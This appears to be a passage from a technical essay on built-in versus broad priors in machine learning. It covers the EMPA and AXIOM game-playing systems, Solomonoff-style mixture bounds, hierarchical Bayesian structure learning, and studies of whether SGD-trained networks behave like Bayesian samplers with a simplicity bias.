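Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, comparing it with 300 people and with DDQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error. Objects appeared as plain coloured blocks to people and models alike, so that a picture of a key, for example, could not reveal its use. They measured efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step, so a player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005.

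EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher on about two thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two and never won the others. The games kept running while people thought but paused for EMPA, which had up to 24 hours per game, so the comparison favored EMPA in this respect.

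The ablations show that EMPA's performance depends on its exploration and planning methods as well as its prior. When the researchers replaced its purposeful exploration with occasional random moves, EMPA failed badly on games that require a long sequence of actions before any reward. Removing the credit for partial progress, or the method for discarding repetitive imagined states, also made it fail some games completely. Some of these versions failed about as often as DDQN, although they still had the whole vocabulary of objects, contact and goals. No version removed that vocabulary, so the ablations don't measure how much of the thousandfold advantage comes from the prior.

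EMPA compared less favourably in a later paper, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which used twelve games of the same kind. EMPA solved 64% of the levels, people 75% and DDQN 28%. DeepSeek V3.2, a language model that reasons step by step, solved 65% from lists of colours and positions. It was not given EMPA's rule vocabulary, although its prompt described how grid games generally work and its training text no doubt covered many of them. EMPA made better use of what it had learned than the language models did. After winning a level, it needed a median of 34 steps to win it again, close to the 32 for people, whereas the language models needed between 45 and 88.

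### AXIOM

EMPA leaves open how a learner gets from an image to a list of objects. Heins and colleagues (2025) built AXIOM, a system that starts from pixels. It has a prior over objects and their interactions, and contains no neural network.

Each frame has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels. AXIOM explains them with up to 32 slots, each a blob with one position, colour, width and height. If no existing slot explains a pixel well enough, AXIOM adds a new one, so nobody has to specify the number of objects. An object that is present has a 1% chance of vanishing in each frame, as in the earlier table.

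AXIOM then sorts the slots into types by colour and shape, so that what it learns about one red square applies to others. It also builds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left, that all objects share. Each motion is a linear formula for an object's next state.

The last part of the model predicts which motion an object will follow next and whether the player will get a reward. It uses the object's type, position and velocity, the player's action, and the type and direction of the nearest object. For example, a ball usually keeps falling, but if the nearest object is a paddle directly below it, the next motion is upwards. When an event fits none of the existing patterns, AXIOM records it as a new pattern.

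Without merging, this would produce a long list of single events. Suppose the player loses a point when the ball lands at the left end of the bottom edge, and later when it lands in the middle. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging similar records and keeps a merger if its predictions of motion and reward get no worse. The merged record can cover the whole bottom edge, including places where the ball has never landed.

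To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions three times each, or 49,152 simulated steps for every real one. It scores each sequence by the expected reward plus a bonus for learning about the game.

Heins and colleagues wrote ten small games for the test and allowed 10,000 steps in each. They compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural systems known for learning from little data. BBF learns the value of actions directly, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and plans with it. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

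| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 |
| Bounce (Pong) | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
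| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Impact (Breakout) | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
| Jump (leap over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 |

Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM did at least as well as both baselines in every game, but its averages in Cross and Drive were lower than theirs. It was clearly ahead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. In Hunt, BBF scored about as well after 100,000 steps as AXIOM did after 10,000, a roughly tenfold saving in steps. In Gold, neither baseline caught up with AXIOM even after 100,000 steps.

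Merging accounts for most of the advantage in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions and must apply what it learns in one place everywhere else. In another variant, the researchers fixed the distance at which objects can interact instead of letting AXIOM learn it. This more specific knowledge raised the score from 180 to 234 in Explode and from −49 to −22 in Drive, as one would expect, since they had tuned the distance to the games.

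Removing the bonus for new information raised the score in Cross from −68 to −7 because the agent stopped trying to cross the road after a few cars hit it.

AXIOM has no counterpart to EMPA's chasers and avoiders. In Bounce, a computer opponent moves its paddle to return the ball, but AXIOM can represent this only as a pattern of motions and cannot infer a goal behind it. The results are therefore evidence only about object priors. Even that evidence is limited, because every variant of AXIOM used slots, and the two systems it was compared with differ from it in their learning rule and planning as well as in their priors.

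### Worlds that fit the prior

Both systems did well in worlds that suited their assumptions. EMPA played games written in the Video Game Description Language, which specifies a game by its objects, their interactions and the conditions for winning. EMPA's hypotheses are rulebooks in a subset of the same language, so they were likely to include the game's true rules or something very close to them. Heins and colleagues likewise designed their games around single-coloured objects that follow continuous paths and only occasionally interact.

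Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether EMPA would work as well in worlds that match its hypotheses less closely. They answer partly that they wanted to model how people learn, and people bring prior knowledge to a new game. Players do much worse when a game hides the usual cues to what its objects are. They also say they did not intend DDQN as a serious rival account of human learning. They take the gap between EMPA and DDQN to show how much such knowledge could help, whether engineers build it in or a machine acquires it some other way. This is a fair reading of the results, and a much weaker claim than saying that machines need built-in priors on objects and agents. Heins and colleagues say that having to engineer their priors is a limitation, and they hope later versions will infer them from data.

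The same problem affects newer benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* restricts its games to core knowledge, so a prior on objects and agents is bound to suit them. In March 2026, it reported scores below 1% for the leading AI systems. By July, *Tycho* (2026) had AI models write programs that simulate each game, and each of its sixteen configurations averaged between 98.68 and 100 on the public games. The paper notes that the system relies on some assumptions specific to the benchmark, such as conventions for the reset button and the numbered actions.

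### Deciding what counts as an agent

A program can't use "acts with intent" as a definition, and a definition in terms of goals can't distinguish agents from other objects unless the possible goals are limited. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways for the dot to take five steps. Suppose the possible goals are to follow each of these paths exactly, all with equal probability. A perfectly rational agent with an unknown goal then takes any given path with probability 1/1,024, the same as a dot that drifts at random, so no five steps could provide evidence either way.

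The dot example worked because it allowed only four goals. EMPA's list is also short, since its agents can only chase or avoid other objects. It does not include a guard who patrols a corridor or an opponent who feints left before going right. A longer list could include them, but each goal would then have a lower prior probability and require more evidence. One solution is to give simple goals more weight than complicated ones. The prior on agents then depends on a preference for simplicity that is not specific to agents.

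The theory of choice is another weak point. *NIPE* notes that its formula handles random deviations from the best action but not other kinds of limited rationality. If someone always takes the same wrong turn on the way home, this learner will infer that they are going somewhere else.

### From pixels to objects, and the cost of inference

Even the prior on objects is hard to apply to real images. Each slot in AXIOM has a single average colour, so a person in a red shirt and blue trousers would probably become two objects. Heins and colleagues tested it only on simple, single-coloured shapes. They mention another system that avoids the problem by taking its objects from a pretrained vision network, but there the network has learned what an object is, and the prior only uses the result.

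Exact inference is infeasible even for AXIOM's simple frames. There are 32³³⁶⁰⁰ ways to assign 33,600 pixels to 32 slots, a number with 50,574 digits. AXIOM therefore approximates the posterior by treating the slots as independent and keeping only the best-fitting pattern for each event, much as EMPA keeps only one rule for each kind of collision. These shortcuts help AXIOM update its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3, although its planning takes another quarter to half a second.

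Goals add to the computation required because inverse planning includes ordinary planning. To interpret one move by an agent with 50 possible goals, the learner has to work out how well that move would serve each goal. If the agent is responding to other agents, each of those calculations includes another inference of the same kind.

### When the prior is wrong

EMPA assumes that a collision between the same two classes always has the same effect. It attributes any exception to the player's state and adds the simplest condition that fits. If touching a chest gives a point half the time at random, EMPA cannot express this as a rule and would keep attributing the outcome to whatever the player happened to be carrying. Tsividis and colleagues point out that people can still learn when such principles fail, and suggest a hierarchical prior that would allow for random effects and hidden object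 subtypes.

AXIOM's assumption that colour identifies an object's type caused a milder problem. When the researchers changed every object's colour halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types, and its scores often fell while it relearned their behaviour. Making it identify types by shape alone solved this in Explode but made no difference in Hunt, where the rewards and obstacles have the same shape. BBF, which has no explicit representation of objects, seemed unaffected by the new colours, possibly because it had learned so little by then.

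A learner with a soft prior can recover quickly from a mistake if it keeps receiving data. Suppose the learner is 99% sure that a dot is an agent heading north, but the dot is drifting at random. Each step provides an average of 1.3 bits of evidence for random drift, so the learner reaches even odds after about five steps.

But a learner that acts on its beliefs may never see that evidence. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes this problem in language models that play *ARC-AGI-3* games. The models have strong expectations from other video games about what objects mean and what counts as winning. A model can play competently within a few hundred moves if these expectations are right, but if they are wrong, each move follows from the mistaken interpretation and reinforces it. For example, a learner that mistakes a harmless object for a pursuer will stay away from it and so never find out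 that it is harmless.

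## Why a broad prior may cost only a few extra bits

Defenders of broad priors claim that a learner can let the data determine the structure and need only slightly more data to do so. The claim rests on a theorem about log loss, and the proof is short.

### The mixture bound

Suppose a broad prior gives weight w to a structural model S, for example a program that moves a few objects around a screen. The learner's probability for any series of observations x is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses:

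P(x) = w × S(x) + the weighted probabilities from all the other hypotheses

The other terms cannot be negative, so P(x) is at least w × S(x). Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

total log loss of the broad learner ≤ total log loss of S + log₂(1/w)

The proof assumes nothing about the amount of data or its source, so the bound holds for any number of observations, even if S is false. If w is 1/1,000, the broad learner never falls more than 9.97 bits behind S. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) calls the underlying inequality "dominance".

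In the table, S saves half a bit on every observation compared with an unstructured model, which has the other 999/1,000 of the prior.

| Observations | Bits S saves over the unstructured model | Bits the broad learner loses relative to S | Posterior probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 4.96 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 8.98 | 50.6% |
| 30 | 15 | 9.92 | 97.0% |
| 40 | 20 | 9.96 | 99.9% |
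| 100 | 50 | 9.97 | Nearly 100% |

For the first ten observations, the broad learner gets almost no benefit from having S in its class. By the 40th, it predicts much as S does, and after that it loses almost nothing more relative to S. In effect, it runs about 20 observations behind a learner that started with S, because it takes 20 observations at half a bit each to offset the 10 bits.

S may have unknown details, such as how heavy each ball is. Learning a continuous quantity typically takes about another half a bit each time the number of observations doubles, so the total keeps growing slowly. But a learner that had S from the start must learn the same details, so the gap between the two learners is still at most 10 bits.

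No way of dividing up the prior can avoid the extra bits for every model at once. Suppose there are 1,024 models, each certain of a different sequence. The learner's probabilities for those sequences cannot add up to more than one, so at least one sequence gets 1/1,024 or less, and the learner loses at least 10 bits if that sequence occurs. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proves more generally that no other predictor can have significantly smaller bounds.

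A few extra bits may still mean many extra mistakes in a noisy world. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, extended the analysis from log loss to any bounded loss, such as one point per wrong guess. If the true model has weight w, the 2007 version of the result gives

√(expected mistakes of the broad learner) ≤ √(expected mistakes using the true model) + √(2 ln(1/w))

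With w = 1/1,000, the last term is 3.7. If a learner that knows the true model is expected to make 100 mistakes, the broad learner is expected to make at most 188. If the first figure is 10,000, the limit is about 10,760. The gap can grow in absolute terms even as it shrinks as a proportion. The result is much stronger in a world without randomness, where the probabilities that the broad learner gives to wrong answers add up to at most ln(1/w), or 6.9, over all time.

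### Solomonoff's prior

The weight of 1/1,000 was arbitrary. Solomonoff's universal prior sets the weight of each hypothesis by the length of its description:

w = 2⁻ᴷ

K is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the hypothesis. One way to picture this prior is to feed a general-purpose computer with coin tosses instead of a program. The chance that the first 100 tosses spell out a particular 100-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. (The programs have to mark their own ends, so that none is the beginning of another. Otherwise the weights could add up to more than one.)

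Substituting this weight into the mixture bound gives log₂(1/w) = K, so the broad learner's excess loss is at most the length of the program that describes the structure.

The same reasoning applies to an entire structural prior. If a program can compute the predictions of a learner with priors on objects and agents, including how that learner updates, the program is one of the universal learner's hypotheses. Hutter shows that the universal learner's total log loss exceeds the structured learner's by at most the length of this program, plus a constant. This holds even if the process that generates the data is uncomputable.

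Nobody knows how short a description of objects can be, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Suppose a programmer writes one in 500 characters, which take 4,000 bits at eight bits each. In the earlier example, treating the moving square as an object saved 198 bits per movement compared with predicting each pixel separately, so about 20 movements would offset the 4,000 bits. It would take longer if the comparison were with a less naive method. Knowing the dot's goal saved only about 1.15 bits per step on average compared with assuming random drift. If a description of agents also took 4,000 bits, offsetting it would take about 3,500 steps.

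A learner has to learn a shared concept only once. EMPA gave each rulebook a prior of about 2⁻¹²⁵, so finding the right one could take up to 125 bits per game. A learner with a broad prior would also have to find the vocabulary in which EMPA's rulebooks are written. If that took 9,000 bits, it would add an average of 100 bits per game over 90 games, and a ninety-first game would need no more bits for the vocabulary.

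### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on its programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine, the general-purpose computer that runs it. Any such machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so the shortest descriptions of the same data on two machines differ in length by at most the length of the interpreter.

Suppose language A has commands for objects and describes a structure in 300 bits. If an interpreter for A takes 2,000 bits to write in language B, the structure takes at most 2,300 bits in B. If using the structure saves half a bit per observation, a learner using A needs 600 observations to save as many bits as the description takes, and a learner using B may need 4,600. This difference hardly matters with a billion observations, but with 1,000 it can determine whether the learner benefits from the structure at all.

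The online essay *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* compares people's everyday concepts to a language of this sort. A cook needs separate concepts for boning knives and filleting knives, while most people manage with "kitchen knife". Situations that are easy to describe in someone's concepts get a higher prior than exotic ones. This works well in the settings where the concepts were formed but can fail elsewhere. In the essay's example, concepts suited to social life may make Thor seem a simpler explanation than Maxwell's equations.

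Choosing a language therefore means choosing a prior. A designer who picks one with short words for "object" and "agent" adopts a soft structural prior, whatever they call it. The dispute is then partly about how many bits the designer should save the learner.

Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter. He proposes treating all existing scientific knowledge as earlier data, which would be long enough to make the choice among reasonable machines unimportant. This is a good answer for a scientist who has that knowledge, but it does not help a learner that starts with no earlier data.

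### How the data select a structure

A hierarchical prior divides its probability among several kinds of structure, then among the possible details of each. Bayesian inference compares the kinds by their marginal likelihood, which penalises flexibility that isn't needed to explain the data.

Hutter compares two hypotheses about ravens. One is the strict law that all ravens are black. The other is a flexible model in which some unknown fraction of ravens are black, with every fraction from zero to one equally likely. The flexible model can fit a run of black ravens perfectly by setting the fraction to one. But its marginal likelihood averages over all the fractions, most of which fit badly, so it gives n black ravens in a row a probability of only 1/(n + 1), while the law gives them a probability of one.

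If the law and the flexible model start with equal probability, the law's posterior probability after 100 black ravens is 101/102, or 99%. The learner then assigns a probability of 1/10,404 to the next raven not being black, compared with 1/102 under the flexible model alone. A single white raven would rule out the law, and the learner would continue with the flexible model, having lost one bit by considering the law.

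Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum applied this idea to whole systems of categories in 2008. Their program had to decide whether a set of things is best arranged as a tree, a ring, a chain, a grid or some other form. Each form has a small grammar that limits the connections, so that in a ring, for example, every node has exactly two neighbours. For data D, a form F and a particular structure S,

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

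The likelihood P(D | S) is high when neighbours in the structure have similar features, and P(S | F) is higher for structures with fewer nodes. The program searches for the combination of S and F with the highest posterior probability.

The designers had listed every form in advance. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum, 2016) replaced the list with a prior over all possible graphs. Each extra connection divides a graph's prior probability by about 400, so it has to improve the fit by at least 8.7 bits to be worth including. With 33 animals there are 528 possible connections and so 2⁵²⁸ graphs, not counting those that group similar animals together.

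| Data | Result with the listed forms | Result with the prior over all graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 33 animals, 102 features | Tree | Roughly a tree, but with sea mammals also near the fish and the penguin |
| 13 US Supreme Court justices, 1,596 cases | Chain from liberal to conservative | Similar chain with two extra connections and one gap |
| Similarity of 14 colours | Ring | Ring |
| Faces varying in race and masculinity | Grid | The same two dimensions in a less regular grid |

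The program found the colour circle even though nothing in the second prior mentions rings. In all ten runs, it also recovered artificial structures that the list could not represent, such as a ring of trees. Lake and colleagues then tested whether the structures could predict people's judgments, such as how strongly a fact about cows and chimps suggests the same is true of horses. For mammals, the sparse graph did about as well as a tree. For city locations, it did much better than a tree but somewhat worse than a two-dimensional map.

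This is good evidence that a broad prior can find structures nobody listed. It does not show how much more data a broad prior needs, because both programs ran on the complete datasets. The second prior also has some built-in structure, since it still assumes that a graph can describe each domain and that neighbours in the graph are alike.

### Learning a theory of causality

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, did measure the amount of data. They asked whether a learner could discover what an intervention is, meaning a change made from outside a system, such as someone flipping a switch. The correct theory had three laws:

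- Nothing inside the system causes an intervention.
- An intervention directly affects at most one thing.
- A certain observable feature marks interventions.

The learner had 11 possible laws, some of them useless or wrong, and could combine up to five. This gave 691 consistent theories, all with the same prior probability. The learner observed 50 systems of four variables each and had to work out both the general theory and what caused what in each system.

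In most runs, the learner found the correct theory after fewer than 30 observations per system. By about 60, it worked out the individual systems as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. It often learned the theory before it had worked out most of the systems, an effect Goodman and colleagues call "the blessing of abstraction".

The mixture bound helps explain why. Each theory has a weight of 1/691, so not knowing the theory adds at most 9.4 bits in total. Each system has 543 possible causal structures, so without a theory, not knowing the structure can add as much as 9.1 bits per system, or about 450 bits for all 50. Evidence about the theory also accumulates across systems. If each system provides only 0.3 bits in favour of the true theory over a rival, 50 systems provide 15 bits, even though no single system provides enough to determine its own structure. In the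 experiment, learning was very slow with only five systems, even when the total number of observations was the same. With 500 systems, the learner caught up with the other conditions after three observations of each system.

Learning with the broad prior became extremely slow when no observable feature marked interventions, although the laws about interventions were still in the hypothesis class. Imperfect clues were enough to fix this. Two features that each marked a quarter of the interventions worked nearly as well as one that marked them all. Goodman and colleagues suggest that infants might get such clues from the feeling of causing something themselves, or from an innate detector for agents. They call their position "minimal nativism", meaning a powerful general learner with a few simple detectors instead of an innate theory.

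The slow case is consistent with the mixture bound. If the correct theory gains probability slowly, it is predicting only slightly better than its rivals, so the learner incurs little extra log loss by not knowing which theory is correct. But a learner that has to change something may need to know what an intervention is long before that knowledge much improves its predictions.

Two related papers support this division of labour. *Learning to Learn Causal Models* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010) presents a hierarchical model that learns new causal systems faster after experience with earlier ones. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) says that some constraints on a learner's hypotheses must be innate, but that models like these can help explain how the learner acquires the rest.

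### Long descriptions and short tasks

A bound of K bits is reassuring only if K is small compared with the number of bits the structure saves. The table shows how many observations it takes for the bits saved to equal the length of the structure's description.

| Length of description | Saving of 0.5 bits per observation | Saving of 100 bits per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 20 | 1 |
| 1,000 bits | 2,000 | 10 |
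| 1,000,000 bits | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |

If knowing a structure saves half a bit per observation, it can save at most 25 bits on a task with 50 observations. When the structure takes 1,000 bits to specify, the bound guarantees nothing useful on that task. If the observations are yes-or-no answers, for example, guessing each by coin toss would lose only 50 bits. To use the structure on such a short task, the learner must have found it in earlier tasks, or somebody must have built it in.

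A process with a long description can still be learned quickly. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total loss allows for hundreds of thousands of errors, which is far too pessimistic, since anyone who has seen the picture a couple of times expects to see it again. A better bound on future errors counts only the information about the true process that the data have not yet supplied, plus a small term for the number of observations. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) improves this kind of result. The repeated picture is easy to learn because the first observation reveals almost everything. A million-bit model of how animals move would be much harder to learn if each observation revealed only a fraction of a bit about it.

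### One crucial prediction

The bound limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs, so the learner could lose all 10 bits on a single prediction. Suppose engineers have tested the metal in a bridge a million times at ordinary temperatures. A structural model with weight 1/1,000 predicts that the metal will break below −40°C, and every other hypothesis predicts that it will hold. They all make the same predictions for the million tests, so the structural model's probability is still 1/1,000. On the first night below −40°C, the learner gives a 0.1% probability to a break. If the metal does break, the bridge may collapse, even though the learner's 10-bit loss is within the bound.

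Hutter acknowledges that the bounds on total loss give no guarantee about the next observation. For example, suppose the sun has risen every day so far. The universal prior gives an exception on day n a probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest description of n. Day 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, which has a short description, so the prior gives an exception on that day a higher probability than one on an ordinary day around then. The bound on total loss limits how often the prior can give such exceptions a high probability.

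Log loss also weights all bits equally. *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, an online essay, gives the example of a video of moving cubes. A few numbers describe how the cubes move, but scratches and changes in the light may account for more of the information. A learner with limited capacity that minimises log loss may therefore use most of that capacity on scratches. An ideal Bayesian learner does not have this problem, because it can model the scratches without neglecting the cubes. For a real system, a prior that singles out solid objects could help by directing capacity to what the system's designers care about.

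### Search

The mixture bound assumes that the learner can compute the mixture. This is impossible for the universal prior, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify all of them.

Even a computable version would be far too slow if it tried one program after another, because the search time doubles with each extra bit of description, while the data needed grow only in proportion to the description's length. A structure that takes 100 bits to describe and saves half a bit per observation makes up for its length after about 200 observations. But there may be about 2¹⁰⁰ programs of that length or less, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

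The experiments with hierarchical priors avoided this problem in different ways. Goodman and colleagues kept their world small enough to check every theory and every causal structure. Lake and colleagues used a search that repeatedly splits and merges groups but isn't guaranteed to find the best graph. They also excluded trees whose branching points contain no objects, because allowing them would have made the search much harder. If a learner's search never finds a structure, that structure might as well have a prior of zero. Whether training a large neural network is a good enough search is an empirical question.

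### When no hypothesis is true

The comparison with S still holds under misspecification, because its proof does not assume that any hypothesis is true. The broad learner does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, after allowing for that hypothesis's prior weight, though even the best hypothesis may predict poorly. The stronger result, that the learner's predictions approach the true probabilities, does require the class to contain a true hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes this assumption explicitly for Bayesian prediction in general. The assumption is easier to accept with the universal prior, because it then requires only that some computable process generates the data.

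A narrow structural prior is more likely to exclude the truth, and the resulting loss can grow without limit. For example, suppose a learner is certain that objects affect each other only by touching, and it watches balls roll past a box. On half the trials, the box is labeled "magnet" and the ball curves. This learner cannot connect the label to the ball's path, so at best it can treat curves as random and give them a probability of one half. A learner that allows action at a distance soon predicts every curve, while the first learner keeps losing one bit per trial, or a million bits over a million trials.

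A designer can get most of the benefit of both priors by mixing them. If the learner gives half its probability to a structural prior and half to a broad one, the mixture bound guarantees that it loses at most one bit more than it would have with the better of the two alone. If objects take 4,000 bits to describe, a learner with only the broad prior can lose up to 4,000 bits more than one that starts with the object prior. The mixture reduces that maximum to one bit. If the object prior is wrong, including it adds at most one bit to the loss. For log loss, the bound is therefore a better argument against requiring built-in structure than against including it.

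If EMPA had used such a mixture, with half its prior on rulebooks that allow random effects, it could have learned about the chest that gives a point at random, and it would have lost at most one bit in each game without random effects. It would also have needed a way to search the extra rulebooks, which the bound does not provide.

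## Whether trained networks behave as if they had a broad simplicity prior

Training a neural network is a practical way to search a very large class of functions. Training never calculates a posterior, but some researchers argue that it gives much the same result as Bayesian learning with a broad prior that favours simple functions. Their argument starts from the number of weight settings that compute each function.

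### Counting weight settings

For example, a single unit might have two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, each coded as 1 or 0. It outputs yes if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero, and each of b, w₁ and w₂ can be −1, 0 or 1. There are 27 possible settings of b, w₁ and w₂, and 16 possible yes-or-no functions of the two inputs.

| Function | Settings that compute it | Probability if all settings are equally likely | Probability if all functions are equally likely |
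|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 12 | 44% | 6.25% |
| Always yes | 4 | 15% | 6.25% |
| Eleven others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 each | 3.7% each | 6.25% each |
| Three others, such as "exactly one input is 1" | 0 | 0 | 6.25% each |

Most of the copies come from weights that make no difference. If b is −1, for example, the unit can only answer yes when both weights are 1, so the other eight combinations of w₁ and w₂ all compute "always no". ("Always no" has more copies than "always yes" because a total of zero counts as no.)

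Suppose a learner sees that the answer is "no" when both inputs are 0 and when only x₁ is 1. Of the 27 settings, 15 fit these data, and 13 of those also output "no" when only x₂ is 1. An even prior over settings therefore gives "no" an 87% probability in that last case, while an even prior over functions gives it 50%.

The imbalance grows quickly with size. Suppose a network has 100 weights with two possible values each. If a function requires particular values for 20 of them and the other 80 can be anything, 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ settings compute it, so its prior probability is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A function that requires 60 particular values has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. Each additional weight that must have a particular value halves the function's probability, much as each extra bit of program does under Solomonoff's prior. The symmetries between hidden units do not add to this imbalance.

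### Simple functions in random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled up to ten billion random weight settings for a neural network and recorded how often the network computed each function. The network had 7 binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and could compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions of those inputs.

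The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r). The most common function turned up in about 1% of draws, whereas if all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If the formula holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws are enough to confirm only about the top ten of those orders. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which means their lists of answers kept repeating the same patterns. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

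To explain this, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem about maps from random inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an approximate description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the probability of each function. A complicated function therefore cannot have a high probability, but simple functions may still be rare, and the theorem does not prove that any given network is biased toward simple functions.

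A bias of this kind helps only if the functions people want to learn are simple too. The same small network generalised poorly when the target was a complicated function. For realistic problems, one can use the marginal likelihood to check whether the bias suits the data. If a learner draws functions from its posterior and all of them fit the m training labels, their average error E on new examples satisfies

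−ln(1 − E) ≤ (ln(1/P(d)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

except with probability δ. P(d) is the marginal likelihood of the labels. Take 10,000 yes-or-no labels and δ = 0.05. If the prior predicts them no better than coin tosses, P(d) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the limit on the error is 50%, which is useless. If it loses only a tenth of a bit per label, P(d) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the error is at most 6.8%.

### Comparing gradient descent with Bayesian sampling

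The formula assumes that the learner samples from its posterior, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. SGD could in principle end up at rare functions rather than common ones.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared training directly with Bayesian sampling. They trained a network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network got all of them right. They then recorded each network's answers on 100 test images, treating each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of answers as a different function. For the Bayesian side, they drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process, the infinitely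 wide version of the same network.

The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under either method, and the two probabilities for a given function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews. Their explanation is that some functions take up so much more of weight space than others that almost any method of descent is likely to find them.

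The agreement weakened when 20% of the training digits had random labels, which spreads the posterior more evenly across functions. Only 24.3% of the trained networks then computed a function that both methods found. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

One objection is that if the Gaussian process predicts worse than the trained network, its prior cannot fully explain why the network generalises. On clean data, the Gaussian process had a lower average error than the SGD-trained networks on digits (1.61% against 1.88%), but a higher one on a small dataset of measurements from the ionosphere (5.41% against 4.59%). The ionosphere test set had only 50 examples, so the difference there is less than half an example. The objection is therefore weak for these easy tasks. It is stronger for tasks where a network has to learn new features,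 because the Gaussian process cannot do this, and a close match on digits gives little reason to expect one on those tasks.

### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test uses neither the Gaussian process nor gradients. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew complete sets of random weights until one classified every training example correctly. This "guess and check" procedure samples exactly from the posterior, but it is extremely slow. If each set of weights had an even chance of getting each label right, it would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. The team therefore used only two classes of image and between 2 and 32 training examples.

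Chiang and colleagues reported that the guessed networks were about as accurate as those trained by SGD, although the network had over 10,000 weights and could fit the training data while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that weight settings which generalise well take up much more of weight space than settings which fit the training data but generalise badly. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the two methods match only among networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. Without that restriction, SGD does much better.

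Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used. Those weights were drawn from between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs large. Once such a network gets every training example right, its loss is already tiny, so SGD almost stops. With these weights and 16 training examples of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy and guessing reached 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. Smaller weights did not help guessing, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change which class it chooses. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, it improved almost all of them.

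These results refute the claim that the optimiser hardly matters with so few examples. But the guessed networks still got about 83% right after 16 examples, whereas a learner with no inductive bias would get 50%. That difference must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

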